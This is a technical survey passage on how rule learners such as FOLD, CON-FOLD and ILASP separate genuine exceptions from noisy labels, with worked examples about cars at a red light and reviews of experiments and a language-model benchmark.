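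*ALBI* (2026) adapts Popper, an ILP learner that repeatedly generates a program, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to narrow the search. A language model replaces Popper's generator and writes the rules themselves, while an ordinary Prolog system still tests them. A program that passes fits the examples. But the language model doesn't search the hypothesis space systematically, so it may miss a shorter program, and if it finds no program, one may still exist.

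## What makes a counterexample an exception rather than an isolated violation?

A better vocabulary lets a learner express more exceptions, but the learner still has to decide which counterexamples justify an exception rule. Suppose a camera records 100 cars arriving at a red light. Ninety stop, while six ambulances and four other cars drive on. Most people would make an exception for the ambulances and treat the other four as isolated violations. The learner knows only which cars stopped and a few facts about each car, so it needs a test it can compute from that data.

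### Patterns and compression

Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain proposed such a test in 1992, and the FOLD family adopted it. As Shakerin and colleagues summarise it, noise has no distinguishable pattern, while exceptions may have one that the learner can describe in its existing vocabulary. They also credit the 1992 paper with the idea of swapping positive and negative examples to find that pattern.

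"Pattern" needs a definition, because any group of cars has something in common if the description can be long enough. A rule that lists four number plates covers the four other drivers perfectly. *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* (Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain, 1992) offers a definition based on length. An abstract computer reads a hypothesis, the proofs that derive the examples from it, and a code that corrects the examples it gets wrong, then prints the examples. The hypothesis compresses the data if this input is shorter than the output. By this standard, an exception is worth including when it is shorter than the corrections it replaces.

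We can do a simplified version of the calculation for the cars. With only the rule "cars stop", we have to record which 10 of the 100 cars didn't stop. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 cars from 100, so this takes about 44 bits. If the program makes an exception for ambulances, we only have to record which 4 of the other 94 cars didn't stop, which takes about 21.5 bits. The exception therefore shortens the record by about 22 bits. Specifying `ambulance` from a vocabulary of 100 predicates takes fewer than 7 bits, plus a little for the grammar of the rule. If the four remaining drivers have nothing in common, no description of them is much shorter than a list of their number plates.

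In tests on three domains, Muggleton and colleagues found that positive compression identified more significant rules than other significance tests did, and that it reliably marked artificially introduced noise as incompressible. Artificial noise is usually random. If this noise was too, it was the easiest kind to recognise, because a random selection of cases almost never has a short description. Errors in real records often do have a short description, such as "everything the second camera recorded". The same three researchers returned to compression in *The Justification of Logical Theories based on Data Compression* (1994).

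### The jet that FOLD counts as noise

FOLD uses the pattern test without measuring compression or requiring a minimum number of cases. Any condition with positive information gain can start an exception, which is why Polly alone was enough to make penguins abnormal. Likewise, once FOLD had the default that cars stop, a single ambulance would be enough to start an exception. FOLD lists the examples for which it finds no rule, and Shakerin and colleagues regard these as noise. They keep this list because the algorithm couldn't finish without it and because it helps a user spot bad data.

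Their own illustration shows how the second reason can mislead. They add a jet to the four-animal task, as an example of something that flies, and give no further facts about it. (It is an aircraft, not the super-penguin called Jet.) FOLD learns:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
fly(X) :- member(X, [jet]).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The second line means that X flies if X is on a list whose only entry is the jet. Shakerin and Gupta repeat the example and also describe the jet as noisy data, but the label is correct because jets do fly. The background knowledge lacks the fact `plane(jet)`. With that fact, the same example would lead FOLD to learn the general rule that planes fly.

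As it stands, the program has only memorised this jet's label, so it would conclude that a second jet can't fly.

ILASP would behave differently if the mode declarations allowed only variables, because no permitted rule could then cover an object about which the program has no facts. It would leave the jet unexplained or, if the user required a perfect fit, report that the task has no solution. The second result is more useful here because it would prompt the user to look for a missing predicate.

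### An exception that rests on one day

The opposite problem appears in a small dataset that Shakerin and colleagues adapt from a book by Quinlan. It describes the weather on 14 days and records whether somebody played tennis. FOLD-R learns this program:

```
play(X) :- overcast(X).
play(X) :- temperature(X,A), A =< 75, not ab0(X).
ab0(X)  :- windy(X), rainy(X).
ab0(X)  :- humidity(X,A), A >= 95, sunny(X).
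```

The last line makes an exception for very humid sunny days. The data contain five sunny days:

| Temperature | Humidity | Played |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 70 | Yes |
| 75 | 70 | Yes |
| 72 | 95 | No |
| 80 | 90 | No |
| 85 | 85 | No |

The default covers only days of at most 75 degrees, so it never applied to the last two. Only the third day supports the exception. A humidity limit of 80 would have as much support as 95, since the other two sunny days that the default covers both had a humidity of 70. When Shakerin and colleagues put the exception into words, they describe it as applying above 95%, which would exclude even the third day.

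A different default gives the exception more support:

```
play(X) :- day(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)   :- windy(X), rainy(X).
ab(X)   :- humidity(X,A), A >= 85, sunny(X).
```

This program also fits all 14 days, has one rule fewer and doesn't use temperature. Its exception for humid sunny days is now based on three days. FOLD-R could not find this program, because `day` is true of every case and so has no information gain. The two programs can make different predictions for new weather. On a sunny day at 70 degrees with a humidity of 90, the first predicts tennis and the second doesn't.

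The number of cases that support an exception depends partly on which default the learner chose first. Someone who saw only the first program might dismiss the humid day as an isolated violation, although the data contain two more days like it.

### Ratios, tails and confidence

A learner that finds a rule or a list entry for every counterexample produces very long programs on large datasets. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, compared the original FOLD-R with its successor on two of them:

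| Dataset | FOLD-R | FOLD-R++ |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 596 rules, 77% accuracy | 17 rules, 84% accuracy |
| Credit card | 515 rules, 64% accuracy | 19 rules, 82% accuracy |

The longer programs fitted the training data more closely but predicted new cases less well, as we would expect if many of their rules described noise.

Much of the reduction comes from a setting called the exception ratio. FOLD-R++ stops adding conditions to a default and starts looking for exceptions once

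$$\text{cases wrongly covered} \le \text{ratio} \times \text{cases correctly covered}$$

Wang and Gupta used a ratio of 0.5 in all their tests, so the search for exceptions could start when a third of the covered cases were counterexamples. On the Adult data, raising the ratio from zero to 0.5 cut FOLD-R++'s running time from about ten minutes to about ten seconds and reduced the number of rules from hundreds to 13.

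The ratio determines when the search for exceptions starts, but it doesn't set a minimum size for the exceptions found. Some of the 13 rules are very narrow. One abnormality rule applies to people whose capital gains were above $27,828 and at most $34,095. One prediction rule covers 63-year-olds in farming or fishing, and adds conditions on schooling and capital gains. These are patterns in the sense that a short rule describes them, but it is hard to believe that 63-year-old farmers are a real category in the income distribution.

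*Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (2019) describes a related system, SHAP-FOLD, which extracts rules from a trained XGBoost model. SHAP-FOLD looks for exceptions only if a default covers a significant number of negative examples, so it might never look for an exception to "birds fly" if the data contain only a few penguins.

FOLD-SE sets a minimum number of examples that a rule must cover, to counter what Wang and Gupta call the long-tail effect, in which rules learned later cover fewer examples than earlier ones. Users can adjust both the tail ratio and the level of exceptions. Murthy and colleagues left both at their defaults, so their counts of FOLD-SE's exception rules depend on those settings as well as on the data.

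CON-FOLD judges an exception by how much it improves the default. McGinness and Baumgartner give each rule a confidence score, which with their usual setting is

$$\frac{n_p + 4.5}{n + 9}$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases the rule covers and $n_p$ the number it classifies correctly. The added constants pull the score towards one half when there are few cases. A rule with one case, classified correctly, scores 0.55 instead of 1. CON-FOLD removes each exception in turn, recalculates the score of the default, and drops the exception for good if the loss is smaller than a threshold. It then does the same for exceptions to the exceptions that it kept.

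For the 100 cars, the rule "cars stop" scores 94.5/109, or 0.867. With an exception for ambulances, the rule covers 94 cars and scores 94.5/103, or 0.917. The exception raises the score by 0.05, so a threshold of 0.03 would keep it and a threshold of 0.1, which McGinness and Baumgartner use in one example, would remove it.

The score doesn't distinguish rare rules from unreliable ones. A rule that is right in its only case scores 0.55, and so does a rule that is right in 55 cases out of 100. A user might want to keep the first rule and look for more data, but a confidence threshold would keep both or drop both. CON-FOLD attaches scores only to the rules that make predictions, so the user sees how reliable the default is but not how much evidence there is for an exception.

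### What an exception costs in ILASP

ILASP has no separate test for exceptions. Law and colleagues give each example a penalty, a positive whole number or infinity, and define the score of a hypothesis $H$ as

$$S(H) = |H| + \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{unexplained}} \text{penalty}(e)$$

where $|H|$ is the number of literals in the hypothesis. ILASP returns a hypothesis with the lowest score. A counterexample becomes an exception if a rule for it lowers the total, and otherwise it remains unexplained.

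We can work out when that happens. Suppose the default has $L$ literals and all examples have the same penalty $p$. A describable subgroup, such as ambulances, has $v$ members who break the default and $c$ members who keep it. Another $u$ cases outside the subgroup also break it. Without an exception, the score is $L + p(v + u)$. An exception that adds $k$ literals explains the $v$ violators, but now the program is wrong about the $c$ members who kept the rule, so the score becomes $L + k + p(c + u)$. The exception lowers the score when

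$$p(v - c) > k$$

For the cars, the plain rule is `stop(X) :- car(X)`, which has two literals. Suppose the user has declared `ab` and has forbidden the negation of `ambulance`. The rule with an exception is then

```
stop(X) :- car(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)   :- ambulance(X).
```

It has five literals, so $k = 3$. If the user allows `not ambulance(X)`, ILASP can write that literal directly into the default, which makes $k = 1$. The table gives the scores for different penalties and numbers of ambulances when 90 cars stop and four ordinary cars drive on.

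| Ambulances that drive on | Penalty | No exception | Exception through `ab` | `not ambulance` in the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

With six ambulances, either form of exception scores better than the plain rule. With two ambulances and a penalty of 1, the `ab` version scores 9 and the plain rule scores 8 (lower is better), so a learner that has to use `ab` treats both ambulances as noise. It would learn the exception if the penalty were 2, or if it could write the condition directly. With a single ambulance, the direct form ties with the plain rule, and ILASP could return either program.

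The ambulances are the same in every row. Whether two of them count as an exception depends on the penalty and on the form of rule the user allows, and people usually choose both for other reasons. The first exception through `ab` also adds three literals, while a later one, such as an exception for fire engines, adds only two because `not ab(X)` is already in the default. If the user puts the whole default in the background knowledge, the first exception also adds only two.

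The same calculation distinguishes the two versions of the tennis program. In both, the rule for humid sunny days has four literals, counting the comparison as one. Adding this rule as an exception would lower the score only with a penalty above 4 if it covered one day, but a penalty of 2 would be enough if it covered three.

These figures apply only if the user has excluded choice rules. Otherwise, a rule that any car may or may not stop would account for all 100 cars without penalty.

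The penalties can differ. If each violating example has penalty $p_v$ and each complying example has penalty $p_c$, the exception is worthwhile when $p_v v - p_c c > k$. Law and colleagues recommend unequal penalties when one kind of example is much rarer than the other, since ILASP might otherwise treat the whole rare class as noise. They used such weights for a dataset of surveillance video. They compare the effect to oversampling, or copying the rare examples, which is equivalent in ILASP because an example that occurs twice incurs its penalty twice.

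In records of behaviour, six crossings by the same ambulance on six mornings therefore count as much as six crossings by different ambulances. If the camera records one impatient driver breaking the rule every day in a car with a roof box, the learner may make an exception for cars with roof boxes, even though only one person broke the rule.

### Counts and shares

ILASP's condition depends on the number of violators, while CON-FOLD's depends mostly on their share of the cases. This difference shows up as the camera records more cars. The results below are for a record with six ambulances, a record with two, and a record ten times as long as the second. In each record, all the ambulances and about 4% of the other cars drive on.

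| Test | 6 ambulances, 94 other cars | 2 ambulances, 94 other cars | 20 ambulances, 940 other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLD, any positive gain | Exception | Exception | Exception |
| ILASP with `ab`, penalty 1 | Exception | Noise | Exception |
| CON-FOLD, threshold 0.03 | Exception (gain 0.051) | Removed (gain 0.017) | Removed (gain 0.020) |

If the penalty stays the same and the data grow, ILASP eventually learns a rule for a rare exception, but CON-FOLD doesn't, because even unlimited data in these proportions would raise the gain only to 0.02. A tail limit set at a fixed percentage of the training cases has the same effect as CON-FOLD's gain. If the limit is 3% and ambulances make up 2% of the traffic, the learner will never have a rule for them, however many are in the data.

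The right approach depends on the purpose. If the aim is a short program that predicts most cases, an exception that covers 2% of the traffic may not be worth including. But its rarity doesn't matter to someone who wants to know the rules of the road.

### Patterns that arise by chance

A low threshold lets ILASP learn rare exceptions, but also coincidences. Suppose that exactly two of the original 100 cars, ten of which drove on, have some irrelevant property, such as a foreign number plate. The probability that both are among the ten violators is 45/4,950, or 1 in 110. If they are, adding "not a foreign plate" to the default lengthens it by one literal but avoids two penalties, so ILASP adds it.

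An unrelated predicate of this kind has only a 1 in 110 chance of picking out two violators, but with 100 such predicates, the probability that at least one does is about 60%. ILASP's score doesn't account for this, because each literal adds 1 to it whether the user supplied ten predicates or a thousand.

A compression measure can correct for it. In the simplified version above, an exception that covers two of the ten violators and nobody else saves about 6.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 110. Naming one predicate out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, so the net saving is close to zero, as it should be when such a coincidence is about as likely as not. With 1,000 predicates, the name takes about 10 bits, which is more than the exception saves. The exception for six ambulances still gives a net saving, because it saves 22 bits.

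### Different truths behind the same data

More data or a lower threshold could help the tests described so far detect rare exceptions, and a higher threshold could help them reject coincidences. Other errors remain even with an enormous dataset.

Suppose the six vehicles that drive on are taxis, which habitually run red lights in this town, just as the soda buyers pushed in at the deli. The plain rule again has a score of 12 and the rule with `ab` has a score of 9. ILASP prefers the lower score, so it makes an exception for taxis, even though their drivers have no right to one. A longer record of the same behavior would strengthen the case for the exception.

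Now suppose the drivers did nothing wrong, but a badly aligned camera records cars in the left lane as driving on when they have stopped just past the line. Six such errors share the description `left_lane`, so the arithmetic is the same as before. The pattern criterion can identify errors as noise only when they are scattered, and errors with a common cause are clustered.

The learners described here can't separate these cases by name, because they don't use the meaning of a predicate's name. To a reader, `ambulance` suggests an exemption and `taxi` doesn't, but if we replaced both words with `k17`, the datasets would be identical.

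Naming a group of counterexamples doesn't settle whether they are justified exceptions, because that depends on the norm, and the record shows only what people did. Two towns could have the same camera record of 100 cars, including six ambulances that passed a red light. In the first town, an ambulance may always do this. In the second, it may do so only with its siren on, and these six had theirs off, so they broke the rule. The camera doesn't record sound, so a deterministic learner with the same settings, background knowledge and data returns the same program for both towns and must be wrong about one of them. No threshold, penalty or measure of compression can change that, because each is computed from the same record.

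The formula also misses permissions that people seldom use. Suppose ten ambulances reach the light, and four drive on while six wait. Then $v - c$ is negative, and with equal penalties, adding the exception never improves the score, however large the penalty is. Yet all ten may have been free to go. We would expect a mixed record from a real exemption, because a permission leaves people a choice, while a duty tends to make them behave alike.

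### More information for the learner

An expert can set the penalties in a principled way if errors are independent and the expert can estimate how common they are. When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, leaving an example unexplained takes $\log_2((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ more bits than explaining it, which is about 6.6 bits for an error rate of 1% and 3.2 bits for 10%. Choosing one predicate out of 100 also takes about 6.6 bits, so a penalty of one literal per unexplained example is roughly right for a vocabulary of 100 predicates and an error rate of 1%.

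For norms, however, "errors" must include deliberate violations, so the expert has to know how often people break the rule without an excuse, which is much of what the learner was supposed to find out. The expert can also give an infinite penalty to a single example, such as an ambulance whose exemption is certain, and ILASP then has to account for it. This works well if the vocabulary contains `ambulance`, but the expert has already classified the case as an exception, so ILASP only has to describe it.

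Adding predicates is the right solution for the jet, and for the second town if someone can supply a predicate for sirens. The four ambulances that drove on might be the four with their sirens on. That subgroup would then have $v = 4$ and $c = 0$, and the exception would be worth adding even with `ab` if the penalty were 2. But each new predicate enlarges the search and creates more chances for coincidence. It also has to be the right predicate, and the examples that need it don't show which one that is; FOLD's list, for example, contains only the word `jet`.

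The learner can also find its exceptions on one part of the data and test them on the rest, which helps to rule out coincidences. If two cars with foreign plates drove on by chance, the next ones will probably stop. The same method can help to choose a threshold. McGinness and Baumgartner varied CON-FOLD's two thresholds on the Ecoli data, averaging 300 runs for each setting. A low confidence threshold with a moderate threshold for exceptions gave the highest accuracy, and harsher pruning made the predictions considerably worse.

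Held-out data can't test an exception that rests on a single case. If the humid day at 72 degrees is in the training data, no similar day below 75 degrees is left to test the rule, and if it is in the test data, FOLD-R has no reason to learn the rule. Held-out data also don't reveal that the exceptions for the taxis and the camera are false. The taxis keep running red lights and the camera keeps misreading the left lane, so both exceptions predict the held-out record very well.

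The remaining option is to ask a person whether a counterexample is an exception, which is easier with rules than with most other learned models. Wang and Gupta point out that a FOLD-R++ user can correct an unreasonable rule by hand without retraining the model. They connect FOLD-R++ to s(CASP), a system that runs logic programs and prints the reasons for each conclusion in near-English. For one person in the Adult data, the explanation includes a statement that there is no evidence that `ab4` holds, followed by the facts about capital gains that rule it out. With CON-FOLD, a user can supply rules before training, either as fixed background knowledge or as initial rules that the learner may revise.

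A user who reads a learned exception for taxis will probably see at once that it describes a habit, not an exemption. A rule about ambulances looks reasonable, so in the town where it is wrong, the user is more likely to accept it without checking. It would help to ask about a case the camera couldn't distinguish, such as whether an ambulance has to wait if its siren is off. The learner would get a new label from the answer, and the user would learn which predicate to add.

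## How well do learned exceptions hold up on noisy and unseen data?

We know which drivers in the red-light example had an excuse only because we made the example up. Researchers can similarly choose a rule, generate examples from it, mislabel some of them on purpose, and measure how well the learned program predicts the correct labels. Law and colleagues tested ILASP3 this way in 2018.

### Labels flipped at random

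In their first experiment, ILASP3 had to learn which graphs are Hamiltonian. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by arrows. It is Hamiltonian if a round trip along the arrows can visit every point exactly once. The correct program has five rules, shown here with more readable names:

```
0 { use(X,Y) } 1 :- arrow(X,Y).
visited(Y) :- use(1,Y).
visited(Z) :- visited(Y), use(Y,Z).
:- point(X), not visited(X).
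:- use(X,Y), use(X,Z), Y != Z.
```

The first rule lets the trip use any arrow or leave it out. The next two define which points the trip reaches from point 1. The constraints eliminate every trip that misses a point or leaves the same point by two different arrows. A graph is Hamiltonian if the program has an answer set for it.

Law and colleagues generated between 20 and 200 random graphs with up to four points, half of them Hamiltonian, and mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of the graphs. They repeated each experiment 50 times and tested every program ILASP3 learned on 1,000 new graphs. Average accuracy reached well over 90% even with 20% of the labels wrong, although ILASP3 then needed more examples. With only a few examples, it is more likely to fit the errors or dismiss correct examples.

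In the second experiment, the researchers picked one to three weak constraints as a traveller's true preferences and used them to generate up to 200 comparisons between journeys. A wrong label either reversed a preference or ranked one of two equally good journeys above the other. With 20% of the comparisons wrong, ILASP3 again averaged over 90% accuracy, hardly worse than with 5%, and took about a minute on 200 comparisons.

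Law and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to 40% to test whether ILASP3 had done so well only because every program in its hypothesis space was accurate. Accuracy fell to just under 80%, so the space evidently contained inaccurate programs.

The penalty score helps explain why 20% noise does so little harm and 40% does more. If every example has a penalty of 1, an exception that adds one literal improves the score only when the counterexamples in its group outnumber the other cases by at least two. In a group of ten examples that share a condition, the probability that six or more are mislabelled is about 0.6% if 20% of all labels are wrong at random, and about 17% if 40% are. Random errors therefore seldom lead to a learned exception until they are very common. Neither experiment contained a class of exceptions that ILASP3 could have confused with the errors.

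Law and colleagues also wanted to refute the claim in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) that ILP systems can't learn the intended rule if any example has the wrong label. Evans and Grefenstette's own system, ∂ILP, learns rules by minimising a numerical error, as neural networks do. It still found a perfect answer on five of six small tasks with 10% of the labels swapped.

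ILASP3 did about as well as ∂ILP on the five tasks that Law and colleagues tried when up to 40% of the labels were wrong. Beyond 50%, the two systems' results diverged. ILASP3 began to learn the opposite rule, for example "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than", and its error approached 100%. Law and colleagues consider this the right response to mostly mislabeled data. On a list-membership task, ∂ILP's error stayed below 20% even with 90% of the labels wrong. Law and colleagues suspect that ∂ILP could not express the opposite rule because it lacks negation as failure. If so, its low error came from a narrow hypothesis space and had little to do with detecting wrong labels.

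### Rare events in real recordings

CAVIAR is a dataset from surveillance video in which human annotators marked when two people were meeting. ILASP3 had to learn what starts and ends a meeting from facts such as where people are and which way they are heading. Otherwise, things stay as they are by default, as in the stories about John's football.

The data consist of 24,530 pairs of consecutive time points, and the group of people meeting changes in only 22 of them. A program that never predicts a change would be right about 99.9% of the pairs. If every example had a penalty of 1, this program would score only 22, and Law and colleagues thought ILASP3 would probably have returned a program with no rules. They gave each of the 22 changes a penalty of 100, which raises the score for never predicting a change to 2,200.

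They compared the result with OLED, a system designed to learn this kind of rule about events. Precision is the share of a program's positive answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers it finds, and F1 combines the two.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILASP3 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.842 | 576 seconds |
| OLED | 0.678 | 0.953 | 0.792 | 107 seconds |

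OLED found more of the meetings than ILASP3 but raised more false alarms. OLED revises its program as it works through the examples and doesn't guarantee a best solution. ILASP3 does, and Law and colleagues see its higher F1 as a benefit of that guarantee. But part of the difference may come from ILASP3's hypothesis space, which they had narrowed by hand to 3,370 rules. For instance, they left out rules that require two people to be both close together and far apart, and allowed a rule to end a meeting only if the meeting was in progress.

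The test on unseen data was also easier than a test on a new video would have been. The researchers divided the pairs at random into ten parts, so each part contained about two changes, and the moments just before and after a test pair were probably in the training data.

The penalty of 100 worked because the researchers already knew that the rare examples mattered. If the 22 changes had been annotation mistakes, the same penalty would have pushed ILASP3 to find rules for those mistakes.

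Finding the best-scoring program also seems to have helped in a language task that involved splitting sentences into short phrases. ILASP3 had a higher F1 than Inspire on all ten versions of the task, even though the comparison used Inspire's best setting for each. With 500 training examples instead of 100, ILASP3 improved on four of five datasets and Inspire got worse on four of five. Law and colleagues suggest that Inspire, which stops its search after 30 minutes, ends up further from the best program when there are more examples.

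### People who contradict themselves

Some errors come from the people who supply the labels. In one survey, 60 people compared every pair among ten cars, or 45 pairs each. Some of them preferred car A to car B and B to C, but C to A. No set of weak constraints can account for all of those answers, so ILASP3 had to leave some unexplained.

For one person, ILASP3 learned four preferences in order of importance: hybrid cars over others, automatic sedans, smaller engines, and sedans over SUVs. Tested on a tenth of each person's comparisons, held back from training, it predicted 88% correctly. Earlier work had reported 83% for a support vector machine (a standard statistical classifier), 75% for a decision tree and 73% for Aleph.

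Law and colleagues point out that some answers in this test are not really unseen, because if the training data show that someone prefers A to B and B to C, the preference between A and C follows. They therefore ran a harder version that held back every comparison involving one car. ILASP3 still reached 86% on cars absent from its training data. This is better evidence of generalisation than the first figure, although nobody ran the other methods on this version.

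### Misreadings with a common cause

Errors that share a cause are harder to dismiss than random ones. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) studied a common source of such errors, a neural network interpreting unfamiliar images. A network trained on a standard deck of playing cards had to read cards from other decks, and one trained on upright handwritten digits had to read digits rotated by 90 degrees. ILASP or FastLAS then learned rules from the network's readings. The tasks included learning that the highest card in the first player's suit wins a card game, and learning what makes a Sudoku grid valid.

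The network's confidence in its readings set the penalty for each example, so ILASP could more easily leave doubtful ones unexplained. However, networks are often confident when they misread unfamiliar images, and the resulting high penalties push ILASP to explain the misread examples. Cunnington and colleagues therefore also tried a network designed to recognise when an image is unlike its training data.

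On all four tasks, which also included judging crops and classifying rooms from photographs, the learned rules were more accurate than random forests and neural networks that used the same readings. This held even when the alternatives had significantly more training data. When the test set also included unfamiliar images, the advantage lasted until those images made up about 80% of the set.

These errors do share a cause, but the learner had little opportunity to turn them into an exception. Its vocabulary had predicates for suits and ranks but none for the deck, so it could not express "unless the card comes from the strange deck". The false exception at the red light, by contrast, was possible because the vocabulary included `left_lane`. The card labels were also all correct, and only the descriptions contained mistakes. The results therefore show that these systems can tolerate misreadings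 with a common cause, but not that they can detect them.

### A task learned through unreliable sensors

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses ILASP inside reinforcement learning, where an agent is trained by trying out actions and receiving rewards. A reward machine is an automaton that specifies the agent's task by recording how much of it the agent has completed. In one task, the agent must pick up coffee and then go to the office. Arriving at the office earns a reward only if the machine is already in the state "has coffee".

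The encoding of a reward machine uses the same structure as a default with exceptions. The agent's progress follows a link between two states unless something blocks it, and ILASP learns which links exist and what blocks them. With more readable names, part of the coffee machine looks like this:

```
follow(X,Y,E,T) :- edge(X,Y,E), step(T), not blocked(X,Y,E,T).
blocked(start,has_coffee,1,T) :- step(T), not seen(coffee,T).
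blocked(start,has_coffee,1,T) :- step(T), seen(office,T).
```

The first line is background knowledge, and ILASP learns the other two. The last line is there because a separate link leads straight to the goal if the agent finds coffee and the office in the same place.

Each kind of event has a sensor, which can miss the event or report one that did not happen. Parac and colleagues mainly compared perfect sensors with sensors whose detections are correct 90% or 80% of the time. Even the 80% sensors are rarely wrong on any given step, because the events are rare. With two coffee machines on a grid of 108 squares, their formula implies that such a sensor gives a wrong reading only about once in 213 steps. In most of the experiments, only the sensor for the first event in the task was unreliable, and the agent always knew for certain whether it had completed the task or failed.

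Prob-IRM calculates the probability of each event from the sensor readings and samples ten versions of what may have happened in each attempt. Each distinct version becomes an ILASP example, with a higher penalty the more often it was sampled. The agent then practises with the learned machine, and ILASP learns a new one when the current machine too often gives the wrong outcome for an attempt.

On a grid representing an office, Prob-IRM learned to deliver coffee, alone or with mail, about as well as an agent given a correct, hand-written reward machine. It took longer because it had to learn the machine first. On a third task, visiting four places in order, it did well at 90% but worse at 80%, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult set of maps. An earlier ILASP method that assumes perfect sensors solved all three tasks when the sensors were perfect but did worse when they weren't.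 A recurrent neural network, which has a memory but no reward machine, solved none of the three. Prob-IRM also solved three tasks in a simulation with moving balls, where positions vary continuously.

Parac and colleagues also tested a less artificial kind of error by replacing the sensors with classifiers trained on recorded observations. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the event. With these classifiers, both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine performed below their best, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the other agent.

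Longer tasks were a bigger problem. At 80%, performance was high for up to three places in a row, started to decline at four and dropped sharply at five. The chance of recording a successful attempt without errors shrinks exponentially with task length, so ILASP has fewer clean examples to learn from. ILASP's share of the total running time also grew, from under 0.01% for delivering coffee to an average of 27% for visiting four places at 80%.

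One of the method's limits is that it can treat a valid exception as noise, even when the sensors make no mistakes. In one example, the agent can finish by reaching either A or B, and has reached each once. The two runs share a total penalty of 10, so ignoring the run that reached B adds a penalty of 5, while adding a link for B to the machine adds 6. ILASP therefore learns a machine that accepts only A. After more visits to B, it switches to a machine that accepts only B, and later visits to A can switch it back. Parac and colleagues think endless switching is unlikely in practice, because each switch takes exponentially more attempts than the last.

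Unlike with the ambulances, a longer record doesn't help a rare exception here, because the total is fixed and only the exception's share of the cases matters. A rare exception may therefore never be worth learning. To protect rare but valid behaviour, Prob-IRM adds examples generated from the previous machine, which made learning considerably faster in one of the harder moving-ball tasks.

Errors with a common cause also distort Prob-IRM's probability estimates. If the agent bumps into a wall and stays on the same square, the sensor may repeat its earlier reading, and Prob-IRM counts each repetition as new evidence. In a worked example, three identical readings raise the probability that the agent has coffee from 65% to 96%, although the repetitions add no information. Parac and colleagues saw little effect from this in their experiments.

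### Exceptions in worlds the learner has not seen

Unlike these experiments, *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether a learned definition of "abnormal" covers the right cases, using language models as the learners. Each of its 600 problems gives a default with an abnormality predicate and several worlds of 9 to 12 objects in which some objects break the default. The model must write one formula that defines "abnormal" for all the worlds, and a logic solver checks it exactly.

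The benchmark uses bare symbols, but we can read one of its defaults as "anyone who works for a bank has insurance, unless abnormal". Suppose Ann breaks this default in one world, Carl breaks it in another, and both are married. The formula "married people are abnormal" is valid because the default then holds in both worlds. "Everyone is abnormal" would also be valid, so Batzoglou counts exceptions too. If Ann's world contains four married people, the formula makes three more exceptions than it needs. In a new world, an unmarried bank employee without insurance would make the formula invalid.

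Each problem has five further worlds that the model never sees, which test whether the formula generalizes. Some problems give every fact, while others leave some out. When facts are missing, the formula has to work either for at least one way of filling them in, much like brave induction, or for every way, much like cautious induction.

Batzoglou tested eleven models between January and March 2026. Each had one attempt per problem and no solver to check its answer. The table shows seven of them. It lists the number of exceptions above the minimum and the formula size in symbols.

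| Model | Valid on given worlds | Valid on new worlds | Extra exceptions per given world | Extra exceptions per new world | Formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 62% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 70% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 81% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 82% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 25% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 66 |
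| Kimi K2 Thinking | 72% | 65% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 19% | 3.04 | 4.01 | 7 |

The counts of extra exceptions cover only valid formulas. Most models that found valid formulas still exempted too many objects. Formulas that remained valid on the new worlds typically had about one more unnecessary exception per world than they did on the given worlds. One extra exception per world is a lot, because each world is designed to need only one or two.

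Other formulas stopped working altogether. Batzoglou finds that this happened mainly when a formula had to hold however the missing facts were filled in, while excess exceptions appeared mainly in the other two settings. However, Claude Opus 4.6's validity fell by a similar amount when a formula had to hold for every way of filling in the facts (from 99% to 49%) and when one way was enough (from 98% to 51%).

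GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions on the given worlds by writing very long formulas, but only 28.5% of its formulas that were valid on those worlds also worked on the new ones. Where several models had solved the same problem, formulas no longer than the one used to generate it worked on the new worlds in 85% of cases, compared with 28% for longer formulas. A long formula can handle the objects that break the rule case by case, which is close to listing them by name. This supports ILASP's practice of penalizing every literal. Batzoglou notes that ILASP could attempt such problems, but the tests cover only language models.

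Stronger models have appeared since March 2026, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now. The relation between long formulas and failure on new worlds may well last longer than the ranking. All the facts in the benchmark are correct, so a model must count every object that breaks the default as an exception and never has to decide that an observation is a mistake.

### Exceptions and errors in the same data

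There appears to be no published study that puts real exceptions and wrong labels in the same data and measures how well a learner separates them. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) leaves the problem of distinguishing noise from exceptions to future work. It describes a filter that trains classifiers on noisy data and discards the examples they get wrong. The paper warns that the filter may discard correctly labelled exceptions, because an exception can look just like a wrong label. The filter may also discard correct examples that the classifier cannot represent, as happened to the jet in FOLD's program.

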